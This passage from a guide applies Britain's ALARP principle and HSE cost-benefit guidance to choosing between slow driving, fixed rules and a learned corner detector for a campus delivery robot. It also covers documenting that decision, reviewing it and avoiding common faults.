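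The sum also gives an injury the same weight whoever suffers it. The person who ordered the parcel gets the benefit, while a cleaner who works in the corridors every evening may have 40 of the 100 encounters and never receive a parcel. The Health and Safety Executive (HSE), Britain's workplace safety regulator, handles this by assessing the risk to hypothetical people, such as the person most exposed to the hazard. A team can do the same by repeating the sum for the cleaner, for a visitor and for anyone more likely to be badly hurt in a fall.

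Finally, the sum leaves out the value of time. Driving slowly leads to the fewest expected injuries, but it delays every delivery, including those that never pass a hidden person.

### Slow driving or the combination

The difference between 0.0110 and 0.0100 is about one extra injury per robot every 1,000 years. No realistic trial could confirm a difference that small, but ALARP still requires a reason for choosing the design with the higher figure.

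HSE's *Policy and guidance on reducing risks as low as reasonably practicable* describes a procedure in which the team starts with the safest practicable option and adopts it unless the cost is grossly disproportionate to the benefit. If it is, the team applies the same test to the next safest option. This prevents a team from starting with the design it wants and looking for reasons not to improve it.

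Slow driving comes first. Suppose the robot makes 3,000 deliveries a year, each over 100 metres. Travelling at 0.25 metres per second instead of 1 adds five minutes to each delivery, or 250 hours a year. If an hour of delay costs the university £10, the total is £2,500 a year. HSE's *Cost Benefit Analysis (CBA) checklist* allows a team to count losses from slower operation, but only those that fall on the organisation responsible for the risk, so a visitor's wasted time would not count.

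The checklist also requires the team to subtract any savings. With slow driving, the university doesn't need the detector. If the detector costs £500 a year for each robot, including testing and retraining, slow driving has a net cost of £2,000.

With the detector at its upper bound, slow driving would prevent 0.0031 injuries a year. HSE's checklist values preventing a serious injury, one that takes a few months to recover from, at £20,500 in 2003 prices. The benefit is therefore about £63 a year, and the cost is about 32 times as high.

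The law sets no exact ratio at which a cost becomes grossly disproportionate. HSE gives rules of thumb from the nuclear industry, where the cost can be up to three times the benefit for risks to workers, twice for low risks to the public, and ten times for high risks to the public. A ratio of 32 is well above all of these, so the team can reject slow driving and consider the combination.

Several changes to the figures would reverse that decision:

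- **A more expensive detector.** If it costs £3,000 a year, slow driving is both safer and £500 cheaper, and the combination has nothing in its favour. Spayne and colleagues say that checking training data and managing the risks of AI costs far more than the equivalent work for manual or automated systems, so a team could easily underestimate this figure.
- **Worse injuries.** HSE values preventing a permanently disabling injury at £207,200. If every injury were that severe, the ratio would fall to about 3.
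- **More misses at temporary corners.** If the detector misses 40 per cent of them, slow driving prevents about 0.02 injuries a year, and the ratio falls to about 5.

HSE expects a team to test its conclusion against changes like these, especially when the team wants to reject a safety measure. It also says that a team can't rely on a cost-benefit analysis alone or use one to avoid established good practice. The injury values are more than twenty years old and would need updating. In June 2025, HSE was reviewing its ALARP guidance for inspectors but did not intend to change the principles of its related framework for judging which risks are tolerable.

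The team should also look for designs between the two. HSE points out that a measure may be too expensive across a whole system but reasonable in the places with the highest risk. If four of the five encounters at temporary corners happen on the ground floor, the robot could drive slowly there and follow the ordinary rule upstairs. This design would result in 0.0199 injuries a year and would not need a learned function. It would be a strong candidate if the detector proved expensive or unreliable.

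The team could also use the written rule that compares the camera's view with the map. If it catches 95 of every 100 temporary corners, adding it to the rule for mapped corners would result in 0.0125 injuries a year. Replacing the comparison with the learned detector would then prevent injuries worth only £30 a year, at a cost of up to £500, so the team could reject the detector. If the comparison catches only 60 of every 100, the detector's benefit rises to £386 a year, and a cost of £500 is no longer grossly disproportionate.

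ALARP can therefore require a learned function as well as rule one out. HSE will not accept a less protective option just because it is cheaper. A university could be breaking the law if it saved £500 by using only the rule for mapped corners, instead of adding a detector that prevented far more harm than any fixed alternative.

### When other benefits can justify a risk

By choosing the combination over slow driving, the university accepts up to 0.0031 extra injuries a year to save 250 hours. Convenience can justify a risk only after the team has given safety the extra weight that gross disproportion requires. HSE doesn't accept lack of money as a reason to omit a measure, since a poor company could then run a more dangerous machine than a rich one.

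Occasionally the safer design would defeat the purpose of the business. A company that delivers lunches across a one-kilometre campus can't use robots that take 67 minutes to get there. According to HSE, an inspector could not reject the faster design in such a case, and the company would then have to reduce its risks as far as reasonably practicable. HSE expects these cases to be rare because most businesses can achieve their purpose in several ways. The lunch company might use a separate path or put a kitchen at each end of the campus.

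A measure that reduces one risk can also create another. If staff get tired of waiting for slow robots and carry heavy parcels down the stairs themselves, some may fall. HSE treats a risk from a different hazard as a separate matter that the organisation must also control. If the new risk is still greater than the original one after proper precautions against both, the organisation should not introduce the measure.

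The person who accepts the risk should be responsible for the people exposed to it. British law places this duty on the organisation that controls the work, and HSE (2026) confirmed in the minutes of a January board meeting that the duty includes risks from the use of AI. A supplier can provide evidence about a robot, but neither the supplier nor the engineer who designed the robot can accept the risk on the university's behalf.

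The Royal Navy has a more formal system, in which each risk belongs to a named "duty holder" whose seniority determines how serious a risk to life they may accept. Spayne and colleagues explain that a ship's commanding officer can manage minor departures from the safety rules for military gain, but must refer major ones to someone more senior. A civilian organisation could similarly let a building manager accept a risk of bruises but require a director's approval for any risk of permanent injury. In either case, the person whose budget benefits should not be the only one to sign.

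### The go/no-go step

The go/no-go step in Spayne and colleagues' six-step process is a useful point to make this decision, because by then the organisation has set its main requirements, mapped the surroundings and assessed the risks, including how well an operator could take control when the system changes state.

The expected-harm calculation belongs at this stage because it needs the encounters from the map and the chances of injury from the risk assessment. The answer can differ for each decision the robot makes. At mapped corners, the team would reject the detector, since the building can enforce a speed limit. At temporary corners, the team would try the fixed comparison first and approve the detector only if the comparison missed too many of them.

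The team should be able to say no at this point without losing much. If it has already bought the sensors, collected a year of training data and announced a launch date, saying no becomes embarrassing and the questions become a formality. A small trial of the detector beforehand is reasonable because the team needs some evidence, but the team should set a spending limit before the trial starts.

A "go" decision is also provisional. Under the proposed process, a new system receives only interim accreditation, which the organisation can withdraw at any time. Results from monitoring the system in service update the map of its surroundings, which leads to a new risk assessment and another go/no-go decision. If temporary corners are twice as common as the team assumed, the team needs to repeat the whole comparison. A team can use this step without adopting the rest of the process.

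### What to write down

HSE notes that there is no explicit general duty to record every option, but finds it difficult to see how anyone could demonstrate ALARP without mentioning the ones they discarded. A short table is usually enough. The robot team's might look like this:

| Entry | Evidence | Decision and reason |
|---|---|---|
| **Need** | About 100 encounters a year with hidden people | Avoid injuring anyone whom the robot can't see as it approaches a corner |
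| **Slow driving everywhere** | 0.0100 injuries a year | Rejected: net cost of £2,000 a year for a benefit of about £63 |
| **Rule at mapped corners** | 0.0595 injuries a year | Rejected: no protection at temporary corners |
| **Rule plus fixed comparison** | 0.0298 injuries a year; caught 60 of 100 temporary corners | Rejected: the detector prevents far more injuries for up to £500 a year |
| **Detector alone** | 0.0298 injuries a year, perhaps 0.0714 | Rejected: may be worse than the rule |
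| **Rule plus detector** | 0.0110 injuries a year, perhaps 0.0131; missed 2 of 100 temporary corners | Accepted by the director of estates after an independent review |

The full record should also contain the test reports, the assumptions behind each figure, the names of the people who made the decision and the designs that were nearly chosen. For example, if the detector's supplier goes out of business, the next team will want to know whether the slow ground floor was a close second.

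Developers who follow SACE log their main design decisions and keep a separate justification for them. Hawkins and colleagues also ask for a review by someone independent of the design work, and suggest that for high-risk systems the reviewer may need to come from another organisation. A team that wants to record the fixed alternatives as well has to start its own record before SACE begins.

The last part of the record is a list of events that reopen the decision. These should be specific enough that two people would agree on whether one has happened. For the delivery robots, they might include:

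- an injury, or a near miss at a corner where the robot had not slowed down
- more than ten encounters at temporary corners in a year
- a retrained detector, a new camera or a change to the positioning system
- more than 1,000 sudden stops in a year
- a new group of people in the building, such as children from a nursery
- a fixed sensor that catches more temporary corners, or a large change in the cost of the detector.

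Somebody has to watch for each event. The robots can count their own sudden stops but can't report a corner they failed to detect, so a person would have to walk the corridors occasionally and compare what is there with the robots' logs.

Reopening the decision can either reduce or increase autonomy. If the university bans bags from its corridors and there are no longer any temporary corners, the detector has no purpose but may still cause sudden stops. HSE allows an organisation to relax its precautions when circumstances change, provided the risk remains as low as reasonably practicable.

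### Questions for a reviewer

A reviewer who did not work on the design can test the decision with a few questions:

1. What harm must the system prevent, and did the team write this down before it chose a design?
2. Which fixed responses did the team build or simulate, and who tuned them?
3. Did it consider changing the surroundings, or not doing the task at all?
4. How many trials support each figure, and were they in the conditions where the function matters most?
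5. Which figure would change the choice if it were wrong, and how wrong would it have to be?
6. Could one fault disable both the learned function and the protection around it?
7. Who could get hurt, who benefits, and who accepted the risk?
8. What would reopen the decision, and who is watching for it?

The fifth question is often the quickest way to find a weak decision. For the detector alone, the answer is a miss rate of 5 per cent, and two misses in 100 trials can't rule that rate out. A team that can't answer the question has probably calculated each total only once.

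### Common faults

The most damaging fault in a comparison is an alternative deliberately made weak. Suppose 95 encounters happen at permanent corners, but the team's map includes the corners for only 60 of them. There would then be 0.406 injuries a year under the rule, and the detector would look almost 14 times safer instead of twice as safe. Somebody with a floor plan could correct the map in an afternoon. A team can also rig the comparison against slow driving by testing it at 0.1 metres per second, so that a 100-metre delivery takes nearly 17 minutes. Reviewers should ask whether the people who built the losing design would have been willing to put it into service.

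The same thing can happen to the learned function. A manager who dislikes AI might test a detector that nobody has trained on the building's corridors and reject it for missing half the corners. If people leave a lot of clutter in those corridors, someone could be injured because of that prejudice.

Some teams do the analysis after making the choice. One sign is a need that describes the winning product, such as "detect temporary corners using the camera". Another is that the rejected options all have the same date, a week before the review.

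Teams also divide a risk into pieces until each one looks negligible. At an expected 0.0110 injuries per robot a year, a company with 2,000 robots in similar buildings should expect 22 injuries a year. HSE wants organisations to consider hazards and locations together rather than one at a time. A larger fleet can also change the choice of design, because it spreads the cost of developing a detector over more robots.

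Other mistakes are easier to correct. A team may count the time lost through slow driving but forget the cost of retraining the detector, or report a guess to four decimal places. HSE's *Good practice and pitfalls in risk assessment* uses 26 case studies to illustrate errors from other industries. A reviewer who finds one of these mistakes should ask the team to redo the calculation before arguing about the conclusion, since the ranking may not change.
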